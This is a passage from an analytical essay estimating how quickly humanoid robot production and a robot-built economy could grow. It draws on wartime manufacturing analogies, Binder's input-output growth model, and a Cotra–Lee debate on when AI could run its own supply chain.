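For humanoids, they assume that the doubling time lengthens to nine months and that output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when the shock hits. The third-quarter shipments fit this path fairly well. They amount to about 64,000 a year, and doubling every nine months from there would give about 230,000 by the end of 2027. A nine-month doubling time is a yearly multiplier of 2.5, which the shock would raise to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years later, yearly output would be between

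200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million and 200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million

This is close to the 10 to 30 million that Denain and Rivière get from the historical cases.

The upper figure is hard to believe, because none of the six products averaged growth of 5.5 times a year even after its shock. The calculation assumes that an industry already growing quickly would get the same proportional boost as one that was barely growing. Of the six, only US tanks were already growing that quickly before the shock.

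The tank figures also show how much the multiplier depends on the years chosen. According to the web page *U.S. arms production*, American factories made 331 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1940, 4,052 in 1941, 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943. Output was multiplied by about 12 in the first year, 6 in the second and 1.2 in the third. The average annual multiplier over the three years is 4.47, the same as Denain and Rivière's figure, but starting in 1941 would lower it to 2.7. As with humanoids today, the fastest growth came from a very small base.

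The growth rate for drone production depends on which country you choose. Ukraine's output of FPV drones rose from a few thousand in 2022 to more than 2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, according to *Industrial scaling*, a page on a personal website. Even if output in 2022 was as high as 10,000, it grew about 14-fold a year over the next two years. But Ukrainians could start by assembling small drones in workshops, whereas a humanoid robot needs precision gears that no workshop can make in large numbers.

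### Is a war economy a fair comparison?

The United States made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. Output by weight, which allows for the shift to larger aircraft, rose 64-fold, doubling every ten months for five years. This is strong evidence that an industry can increase production of a complicated metal product very quickly when it has a guaranteed buyer.

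Much of the increase came from hiring. Slackfeed's *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (2024) quotes figures showing that airframe companies employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943, with another 339,000 people building engines. The country also gave up other goods. Americans had bought an average of 3.3 million cars a year before the war, but carmakers sold only 139 in 1943, according to a paper on the website of San Jose State University. A robot maker in peacetime would have to outbid other employers for workers and other manufacturers for machine tools.

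Converting car factories was also harder than many people expected. Retooling them to make military vehicles shut them down for months, according to EBSCO. When Ford began building B-24 bombers, engineers from the aircraft company Convair had to explain that workers could not make aluminium parts fit by enlarging the holes, as they did with car fenders (General Aviation News, 2020). Ford's Willow Run plant eventually made 650 bombers in a month and employed 42,000 people at its peak (Vintage Wings, *Manufacturing Victory*).

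On the other hand, robots that could do most manual work might attract more money than any wartime programme did, so Denain and Rivière are unsure whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, also starts from wartime conversion but reaches a much faster estimate. He argues that converting existing industry, especially car plants, could raise world production to about a billion humanoids a year, possibly within five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each weigh 135 billion kg in total. If carmakers could turn half of that capacity over to 80 kg robots, they would make about 840 million a year.

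Todd's calculation shows that the world already processes enough material, but mass is a poor measure of the work needed to build a robot. Car plants are good at pressing, casting and welding, but they do not make thousands of strain wave gears for every hundred cars. Today's reducer output would cover about 500,000 humanoids a year, so it would have to grow nearly 1,700-fold to reach Todd's figure. Wartime synthetic rubber grew the fastest of the six cases, and five years at its rate would give about 2,200-fold growth. So Todd's figure is not impossible, but reducer makers would have to sustain close to that pace from a much larger base.

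### Building and staffing the factories

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière put the best case for opening a factory in China at six to nine months, with 10 to 12 more usual, and the typical time in most Western countries at two years or more. Besides constructing the building, engineers have to install and test precision equipment and work out the production process.

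Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. After a shock at the end of 2027, the first converted plants and the first Chinese factories could therefore open in the second half of 2028, but most new Western factories would not open until 2030. Existing humanoid plants with spare capacity could raise output a little sooner.

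Denain and Rivière use Agility's RoboFab to estimate the factory space needed to make 10 million humanoids a year. They assume the 70,000-square-foot plant can make 6,000 robots a year, 60 percent of its target of 10,000. That is about 0.09 robots per square foot, close to the roughly 0.1 vehicles per square foot that car factories make. At that density, 10 million humanoids would need about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. But they put RoboFab's current output at only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the assumed density is at least 12 times what the plant has achieved.

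Building those 20 factories would take about 40,000 workers, at 2,000 per site. Running them would take another 40,000 if they needed as many people as battery plants, or 80,000 to 120,000 if they were more like car plants.

The staffing estimate may be much too low. With 2,000 working hours a year, 40,000 to 120,000 people making 10 million robots could spend only 8 to 24 hours on each. RoboFab plans to have 500 staff, and at the same ratio of staff to floor space, the factories would need about 790,000 people, or nearly 160 hours of work per robot. A rough estimate for Figure's BotQ is similar, at 150 hours. Denain and Rivière reasonably expect large factories to need fewer people per robot, but nobody has yet shown how many fewer.

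Their count also leaves out the suppliers. Judging by Laifual's staff and output, each strain wave gear takes about three hours of work. At that rate, making the 12 gears in each robot would alone require 180,000 people. The United States hired far more people than that for its wartime aircraft plants, so the need for workers would probably not stop the expansion, but training enough people to set up gear grinders could still slow it.

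### Output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière's final projection is lower than the 10 to 30 million from the historical cases, because it allows for factory delays and the supply of reducers. It is the yearly rate of production at the end of 2030, not the number of robots made by then. The table also shows the growth needed to reach that rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027.

| Humanoids a year, end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement | Yearly multiplier over three years | Multiplier if output stays flat in 2028 |
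|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | 2.0–2.5 | 2.7–3.9 |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and factories open on time | 2.9–3.7 | 5.0–7.1 |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands | More than 4.2 | More than 8.7 |

Output would reach the lowest range without speeding up, since doubling every nine months would bring it to 3.2 million. To reach the middle range over three years, output would have to grow at a rate between those of American fighter and tank production. However, Denain and Rivière expect companies to spend much of 2028 building capacity. If output stayed flat that year, it would have to grow five- to sevenfold in each of the next two years. American tank production did that in 1941 and 1942, but it started from 331 tanks, while robot production would start from 200,000 robots.

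Without a sudden leap in what robots can do, output could be far lower. IDC (2026), another market research firm, forecasts just over 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030. To reach that from about 54,000 in 2026, shipments would multiply by 1.75 each year, much slower than the current trend. On IDC's path, output would also be well short of 200,000 in 2027, so a shock at the end of that year would start from a smaller base.

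All of these projections assume that humans do the engineering, management and factory work, so they describe only the start of the loop in which robots make robots. Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up production only after companies have deployed large numbers of capable ones. Robots could help substantially by the time factories made 10 million a year. Even if assembly took 790,000 people, replacing each of them with one robot would use only about 8 percent of a year's output, provided the robots could do the work.

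## Models of growth once robots make robots

Once robots do most of the work, the main limit on output would be how fast machines can make more machines. Several researchers have modelled this stage. No such economy exists, so their models rely on assumptions, but they show which assumptions matter most.

### Output minus wear

The simplest model has one kind of capital, a mixture of robots, machines and buildings that produces more of the same mixture:

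growth rate = yearly output per unit of capital − share of capital that wears out each year

Suppose capital worth $100 million produces $80 million of new capital a year, after paying for materials and energy, and a tenth of the stock wears out each year. The growth rate is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7 a year. If new machines start work immediately, the doubling time in years is

0.69 ÷ growth rate

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 0.7 a year, the stock and its yearly output both double in about a year. The simpler of the two 1980 NASA growth tables has the same doubling time but assumes no wear.

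A short working life can slow this growth a lot, or even reverse it:

| Average working life | Wear per year | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| 3.4 years | 0.29 | 0.51 | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| 1.25 years | 0.80 | 0 | Never |
| 1 year | 1.00 | −0.20 | The stock shrinks |

The 3.4-year life assumes that a robot runs continuously and is replaced after 30,000 hours, when ABB's small arm may need an overhaul. An overhaul costs less than a new robot, so that row is pessimistic.

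Short-lived robots would slow growth much less if they were a small part of the capital. Suppose robots make up 5 percent of it and last one year, while everything else lasts ten. Total wear is then 14.5 percent a year, and the doubling time is just under 13 months.

### When some inputs come from outside

The simple model assumes complete closure. If each unit of output needs something the robots cannot make or do, the outside supply sets a ceiling:

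highest output = outside supply ÷ outside supply needed per unit of output

Suppose people do all the work in an industry that makes 1 million robots a year. Robots then take over 95 percent of the work, and all the people move to the remaining 5 percent. With the same workforce, the industry can now make at most 20 million robots a year. After that, output grows only as fast as the workforce. If the workforce grows 1 percent a year, output would take about 70 years to double.

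| Share that must come from outside | Highest possible rise in output | Time to reach it, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 4.3 years |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 10 years |

Cutting the outside share to a tenth raises the ceiling tenfold, but fast growth uses up the extra room in 3.3 years.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, is not very worried by this ceiling. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and that AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then.

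This reply works only if the outside supply can move to where it is needed. Most factory workers could not quickly learn to scrape the sliding surfaces of a precision grinder. If the few people who can are already busy, output can't rise 20-fold, or perhaps at all, until others learn. The same is true of parts. One large chip plant could supply a million humanoids a year, but a billion would need the output of well over a hundred such plants.

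If outside suppliers can expand as fast as the robot industry, incomplete closure slows growth much less. In the simple model, spending 5 percent of output on imported parts lowers the growth rate from 0.7 to 0.66 and lengthens the doubling time by about three weeks. A closure ratio by cost measures that expense, but not whether the suppliers can expand fast enough.

### Two estimates of about a year

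*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes growth in three stages. AI first makes human workers more productive by directing them. Robots then replace those workers in autonomous factories. Finally, nanotechnology produces tiny machines that can copy themselves much faster than factories can. The paper's two rough estimates for autonomous factories both give an initial doubling time of about one year.

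Their appendix inverts the formulas for both estimates. The time an industry takes to produce its own value in new goods is its capital divided by its yearly output. The appendix also gives values for US manufacturing in billions of dollars that must be in trillions. Binder's data put all private equipment and buildings in the United States at about $27 trillion, so manufacturing's share can't be a few billion.

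The corrected sum is simple. With round figures of $3.5 trillion for manufacturing's equipment and buildings, and $2.8 trillion for the value it adds each year, it is

$3.5 trillion ÷ $2.8 trillion a year = 1.25 years

With the same figures, output per unit of capital in the simple model is 0.8 a year. With wear of 10 percent a year, the doubling time is again about one year. The mistake over billions doesn't change the result, because it affects both numbers equally.

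The estimate is still crude, because much of manufacturing makes food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build factories, and because the $3.5 trillion leaves out the mines and power plants that manufacturing relies on.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a robot with a yearly return of 200 percent, which would pay for itself in under six months. If its owners spent all the income on more robots, the number of robots could double in about four months.

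But a quick payback does not mean the whole economy can grow that fast. The return depends on what the robot's labour is worth, which would fall as robots became plentiful. The new robots would also need factories, tools and electricity. Binder assumes a robot that pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy in the model still takes most of a year to double.

### Learning curves

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. If robots and factories cost half as much to make, the same capital can produce twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

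According to one estimate, the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The estimate is based on how many times production has to double before costs halve, which is 1 to 2.5 times for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy and 1 to 10 for chemicals.

The two ends of that range lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves in steps:

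| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Time until robots double every six weeks | Growth in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 years | 8-fold |
| 5 | 8.75 years | About 33,000-fold |

If learning is slow, an initial stock of one million robots would have to grow to 33 billion before it could double every six weeks. Limits on energy, materials or demand might well stop that growth first.

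A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested that more intelligent designers might learn more from each doubling of production than people have. But past industries usually had years between doublings to test new designs. If production doubles every few months, there is less time to find out whether a cheaper bearing lasts.

The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could then copy themselves. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that automating both could make growth accelerate, because a larger economy produces more ideas, which raise output further. The review also warns that bottlenecks may hold growth back.

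### Binder's model of the whole economy

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replaces the single ratio of output to capital with government data on 398 American industries in 2017. The calculation has four steps:

1. An input-output table shows what each industry buys from every other, such as the dollars of steel in each dollar of cars.
2. A second table shows the equipment and buildings each industry needs for each dollar of yearly output.
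3. A third shows how much of that capital wears out each year.
4. A computer finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest when every industry expands at the same rate and the economy reinvests everything it makes.

The result is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. For every industry, the following must hold:

output = materials used by other industries + replacements for worn-out capital + growth rate × capital in use

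For example, in a made-up economy with two industries, making $1 of machines a year takes $0.30 of steel and a factory with $0.80 of machines. Making $1 of steel a year takes a mill with $1.50 of machines, so making $0.30 of steel takes $0.45 of machines. Each $1 of yearly machine output therefore needs $1.25 of machines across the two industries. Yearly output per unit of capital is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. Subtracting wear of 10 percent a year gives a growth rate of 0.7, or 70 percent a year.

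In this economy, 36 percent of the machines have to be in steel mills. If there are too few mills, the economy has to build more before it can reach full speed.

The American economy's actual mix of industries is far from the mix that would grow fastest. To reach that mix, construction would have to rise from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent.

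Binder tested other rich countries with a coarser version of the model that left out the cost of robots and computers. Excluding two countries with unreliable data, the growth rates ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany, where the economy would take about 1.8 years to double, to 0.68 in France. The rate for the United States was 0.54, so the result does not depend on anything peculiar to American industry.

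### Robots at $30,000 and factories that never close

Binder's robot costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock, so it replaces about four people. At $30 an hour, its work is worth about $260,000 a year. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre. Each server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and replaces about 130 workers. The worker estimate depends on the computing power of a human brain, for which plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

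The model also depends on how many hours factories run. Binder uses survey data for four cases:

| Use of equipment | Growth rate | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Day and night, with realistic stops | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
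| Every hour of every week | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 1.0 year |

Binder's central result is the day-and-night case, which has a growth rate of 0.788 a year and a doubling time of 10 to 11 months. Making robots and their computing ten times as expensive less than doubles the doubling time, because robots are such a small part of the economy.

Even the day-and-night case may understate wear, because it assumes that a machine lasts the same number of years however hard it works. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be only about 0.025 lower.

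### Waiting for buildings and digging for ore

A half-finished factory produces nothing, and the cost of waiting rises with the growth rate. If all new capital takes the same time to start work, the growth rate satisfies

growth rate × e^(growth rate × delay) = growth rate without the delay

A six-month delay lowers a growth rate of 0.79 to 0.59, close to the 0.58 from Binder's full model. The delay is the average wait for each piece of capital, which is about half the construction time because builders install the last parts shortly before a factory opens.

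Mining also becomes more expensive as miners use up the best deposits. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first few doublings, but this lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02. Iron ore is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. An economy that ran entirely on electricity would grow at 0.50 a year with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. It would double in about 1.4 or 1.5 years respectively, before construction delays. Four hours of storage would not last through the night, so an all-solar economy would probably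 grow more slowly than this.

The table adds these costs one at a time for factories that run day and night:

| What the model includes | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Also twice the mining equipment and costlier energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Also delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |
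| Also a typical economic model of how much people consume | 0.32 | 26 months |

No single physical cost comes close to stopping growth. Consumption has the largest effect, and it is a choice about how to use output.

These figures assume the production methods of 2017, which companies designed around human workers. A robot economy would not need offices or driver's cabs. It could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, or return to older methods that need more labour and less equipment. Binder estimates that such changes could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. That range is less certain because it depends on how much engineers could simplify many kinds of equipment.

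### Which industries slow the loop

Binder also calculated a payback time for individual industries, which is how long an industry would take to produce enough of its own product to replace its capital, including the amount its suppliers need. For machine tools, this covers the tools in machine-tool factories and the tools used to make everything else those factories require.

| Industry | Payback time now | Payback time with solar electricity |
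|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Material-handling equipment | 17 days | 17 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

At present, oil and gas extraction is the slowest industry at 41 days. With solar electricity, power generation becomes the slowest, taking about 20 times as long as machine tools, the next slowest in the table. Solar panels need no fuel, but making them takes a lot of energy, and they take a long time to generate that much.

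The whole economy grows more slowly than any of these times suggests, because its industries compete for the same output. A lathe that makes parts for a power plant can't make parts for another lathe at the same time. In this version of the model, which leaves out capital that only human workers need, the economy doubles in about 7 months with today's energy supply and 17 months with solar power. Even if energy were free, it would take between 5 and 6 months.

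Better solar technology could remove much of this delay. Binder describes thin plastic panels that last only a year but would take about 10 days to generate the energy used to make them, their power lines and their storage. The design needs solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and the 10-day estimate leaves out the factories that would make the panels.

### Getting there from today's economy

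The von Neumann growth rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder separately modelled the transition from today's American economy, using 71 broader industries and not letting people's consumption fall.

Machinery and metals grow first and can double within months, because they are now a small part of the economy. Electricity grows the slowest of the important industries, because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. If new capital takes six months to start work and the economy reinvests half its output, electricity generation takes 4.3 years to double. The next doubling takes 2.3 years, because by then the economy has more of the industries it needs.

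Reinvesting more would not help much at the start. Above about 70 percent, the limit is how fast the machinery, metal and construction industries can expand, so there is nothing useful to spend the extra savings on.

Once AI can do all the work, the number of robots grows from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year. This timeline does not include any time investors spend deciding whether to believe that AI can do the work.

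### Part counts and industry tables

Binder's results seem to conflict with Denain and Rivière's parts lists. In Binder's model, robots hardly slow growth. But twenty million robots with 12 strain wave gears each would need 240 million gears, which is 20 years of output even at the higher estimate of current production.

Both can be right because they measure different things. Suppose gear makers need another 5,000 cutting and grinding machines at $1 million each. The $5 billion total is about 0.02 percent of the value of private equipment and buildings in the United States, so it hardly affects a model that counts dollars of capital. But until the machines arrive, robot makers cannot get the gears they need, and factories with spare capacity for car seats or food packaging cannot make them.

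The industry tables treat everything within an industry as interchangeable, so a dollar of spare machinery output can become a thread grinder or a bottling machine. That is reasonable over ten years, because companies can build new grinder plants, but over one or two years it can hide a shortage that stops production. Part counts show today's shortages clearly but become a poor guide once high prices lead suppliers to expand or designers to use other parts.

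The two approaches agree fairly well where they overlap. Binder considers 20 million robots after about four years broadly comparable to Denain and Rivière's projections, which Binder summarises as 5 to 15 million humanoids a year in 2030. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both approaches assume a sudden rush of investment.

### Chip plants with long lead times

Industry averages can hide bottlenecks, and chip plants may be the most important example. They take a long time to build and start up, depend on a few equipment makers, and can take about 90 days to process a wafer. Some critics of Binder's model therefore expect chips to limit growth.

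Binder replies that a growing economy can afford to build chip plants early and in large numbers because chips are a small share of the capital it needs. In an economy growing at 0.59 a year, demand rises about 3.3-fold in two years. If a chip plant takes two years to build, companies must start enough plants now to meet 3.3 times today's demand. That is expensive but affordable if chip plants are only a few percent of all capital.

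Starting plants in advance works once growth is steady, but not at the beginning, since nobody can start a plant two years before realising it is needed. Binder agrees that the most advanced lithography machines might be hard to produce quickly, and that the model's broad industry categories could hide a shortage. Mature-node chips for motors should be easier to scale up than the processors that run the AI.

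### Physical tasks that resist automation

Binder assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, and argues that it could also operate robots. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions that inference. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy, can take far more computing than logic or mathematics.

In Bara's model, output depends on thinking, which computers take over, and on physical work, which people still do. If physical work has a weight of β, then

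growth of output = (1 − β) × growth of computing + β × growth of physical work

The last term includes any rise in people's productivity. With β at one half, output grows by 10 percent a year, doubling in about seven years, if computing grows by 20 percent a year and physical work does not grow. This is much slower than in Binder's model, but growth never stops, because more computing can always make up for some of the missing physical work. If each robot needs a fixed number of repairs that only people can do, more computing cannot replace those repairs.

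In Bara's numerical example, computers can take over thinking after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The gap is this long because the example assumes slow growth in computing power. If computing power doubled every year, the times would be about 3 and 27 years.

The example also assumes that an hour of physical work takes 10²¹ calculations, about 280 times the rate in Binder's central estimate. If that were true of most physical work, even Binder's tenfold-cost case would be much too optimistic. But humanoids already walk and handle objects using small onboard computers that do far fewer calculations, so the figure is probably too high for ordinary tasks. It could be closer to correct for difficult repairs, which few robots have attempted.

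### Who would want so much output

An economy that doubles every year would soon make far more than people buy today. Binder points out that bringing everyone to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is only a little over three doublings, although people might also want new goods that are now too expensive to consider.

Growth could continue beyond that if governments or companies competed for power. Suppose two countries start at the same size and can grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. Binder thinks this pressure would keep investment high and make regulation hard to sustain, because any country that allowed the robots would gain an advantage over those that did not. This is a political judgement that cannot be tested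 with the input-output tables. Countries have sometimes agreed to limit dangerous technologies despite similar pressure.

Others doubt that growth could speed up so much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* notes that rich economies already struggle to keep growing at 3 percent a year. Binder replies that these economies depend on new ideas for growth because they cannot manufacture workers, and that capable robots would remove this limit.

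Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. The model assumes robots that can already do every necessary job, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that such robots will exist by a particular date.

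## Forecasts and disagreements about full autonomy

Estimates of when robots might do every necessary job rest partly on expert opinion, which is weaker evidence than a parts list or a production count because it adds judgement but no new measurements. People who sell the technology are especially poor judges. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that humanoids would match human ability within the year, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In October, the article still described humanoids as far from general-purpose.

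A debate between two experts can still be useful because it shows which facts their forecasts depend on, and some of those facts can be checked.

### Two forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI. It would be reached when AI systems had enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to keep running and making copies of themselves if every human died. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) says this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

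Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, expects it to take much longer. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate, he gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee expects humanoid robots to spread slowly, as earlier robots have. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's robots, which deliver lunches along pavements, seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's driverless cars also work, but the company still needs years to build up its fleet. Lee thinks it will take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

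That delay fits within Cotra's deadline only if it has already begun. If output doubled every year from about 54,000 humanoids in 2026, factories would make about 55 million in 2036, and the total since 2026 would be about 110 million. Half of those robots would be made in the final year, so the early ones would not need to be very capable. But buyers would have to keep paying for the early robots, and Cotra and Lee disagree about whether today's humanoids are the start of such a trend.

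Cotra's forecast also includes a route without humanoids, in which superintelligent AI directs laboratory work and develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it could take decades.

### Bodies or brains

Cotra thinks humanoids are not very useful today mainly because of their "brains". If so, better software could make existing designs useful quickly. In Reuters' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), half a dozen executives and researchers similarly said that Chinese hardware is excellent but the robots struggle whenever a task departs from the programmed routine.

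Letting a person control the robot can separate the two explanations. The person supplies the intelligence, so any remaining clumsiness must come from the body or the controls. At a training centre in Liuzhou that Reuters visited, people with headsets and handheld controllers guide humanoids through jobs such as sorting crates. A novice may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer may need 50. These numbers suggest that the robots' intelligence is not the only problem, although some of the rejected movements may have done the job without being good enough to use as training data.

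It is also unclear how robots will become more intelligent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said in January that no humanoid company knows how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics says more training data will not be enough. Cotra's forecast does not depend on today's methods, though. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI to take over AI research within a few years and then produce systems that learn physical skills from far less data.

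### Hands and touch

Lee also doubts that robots' bodies are good enough, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers cannot collect the right training data because they lack the sensors to record what people feel as they work. One reply is that robots can use different senses, as driverless cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

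Tesla's experience supports Lee. In October 2025, the company had a stock of Optimus bodies without hands or forearms and no clear date for finishing them, according to TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025).

Cotra would want to know whether engineers could build a great hand for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle would be cost, which usually falls with production. The essay *Toward deep automation* mentions a dexterous hand that cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation, training and support.

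Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. That would be easier in a new factory than in an existing chip plant, where technicians reach into cramped equipment.

### How long robots last

Lee argues that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be worth buying, however clever it was. The best public evidence on durability concerns robot hands. In *人形机器人的寿命短板*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Peng (2026) quotes a manager whose company bought hands from a leading supplier. The manager said some broke after lifting 5 kg about 50 times. The supplier called this an isolated case and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load.

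A more typical figure comes from Dong Qinpeng, who leads humanoid development at the warehouse robot company Geek+. He says hands from leading makers last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, and a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. At that rate, the hands would last 30 to 62 days. Simple two-finger grippers almost entirely avoid this problem, but they can't pick up everything in a large warehouse, so Geek+ chose three fingers as a compromise.

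Longer trials of whole robots are less informative than their headlines suggest. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of work and over 90,000 parts loaded, with "minimal hardware failures". The forearm failed most often, but Figure doesn't say how many times. At one grasp per part, 90,000 grasps is under a third of the life Dong gives for a hand. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that AgiBot's G2 worked for 140 hours without a break at a 99.9 percent success rate. That is less than a week, which is too short to rule out the elbow wear Lee describes.

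Older kinds of robot last much longer. Makers of industrial arms claim an average of 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures (Sickler, 2019, *The fake news about robots and their reliability*). If all those failures are in an arm's six joints, each joint fails once every 240,000 to 600,000 hours. A humanoid with 72 equally reliable joints, including 50 in its hands, would fail every 3,300 to 8,300 hours.

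The table shows what each failure rate would mean for robots running day and night, assuming each repair takes another robot eight hours.

| What fails | Time between failures | Share of robot time spent on repairs | Replacements per robot each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An elbow motor, in Lee's example | 1 week | 4.8% | 52 |
| Hands in a warehouse | 30–62 days | 0.5–1.1% | 6–12 |
| One of 72 joints, each as reliable as an industrial arm's | 3,300–8,300 hours | 0.1–0.2% | 1–3 |

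Even weekly breakdowns would take only about a twentieth of the robots' time. Supplying parts would be harder, since a million robots with Lee's elbow would need 52 million replacement motors a year. Hands would be more manageable, as the pair that broke early cost less than 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). If similar hands lasted one to two months, they would cost up to $18,000 a year, which is a lot for a $30,000 robot but little compared with the $260,000 of work that Binder expects from it.

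Poor durability would make a robot workforce more expensive but wouldn't stop it, as long as robots could do the repairs. They might learn fairly soon to unbolt a hand and fit a new one, but finding a worn bearing inside a knee is harder. For now, repair is becoming a business of its own. *Japanese company develops a humanoid robot 'ambulance' for on-the-spot repairs* (James, 2026) describes one example.

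Better data may come soon. Black (2026) points out in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that Agility is now a public company, so investors will get quarterly updates that should cover mechanical problems.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. He argues that thousands of workers know things that aren't in any manual, such as the settings that prevent a fault on one particular machine.

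Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge before then, because automating chip production is so profitable. She adds that AI may learn well enough to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. Lee is less sure that automation would be so profitable. He suspects chip plants have already automated most of their routine work, and that the remaining workers are there for repairs that need rare expertise.

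Experiments in a chip plant are slow, which supports Lee's position. A wafer can take about 90 days to process, so an AI that had to test finished chips before each new adjustment could make only about four successive adjustments a year. It could try many variations at once and measure wafers partway through, which would help a lot. Even with its staff still in place, Nexperia's Chinese business took most of a year to replace its European supply of fairly simple wafers.

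Collier also argued that chip plants depend on thousands of obscure products, and that nobody has much reason to train an AI to make each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and history together from very broad training.

### Scattered jobs and specialised machines

Many of the jobs Lee has in mind are spread across the world, such as climbing telephone poles, crawling under buildings to connect fibre, and fixing whatever goes wrong at a particular mine in Chile. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a typical job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a humanoid that can do everything. He would therefore take a rapid rise in humanoid numbers as a sign that he is wrong.

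Humanoid shipments have risen quickly, but most of the robots go to entertainment, research and similar uses, so they are not yet replacing many workers.

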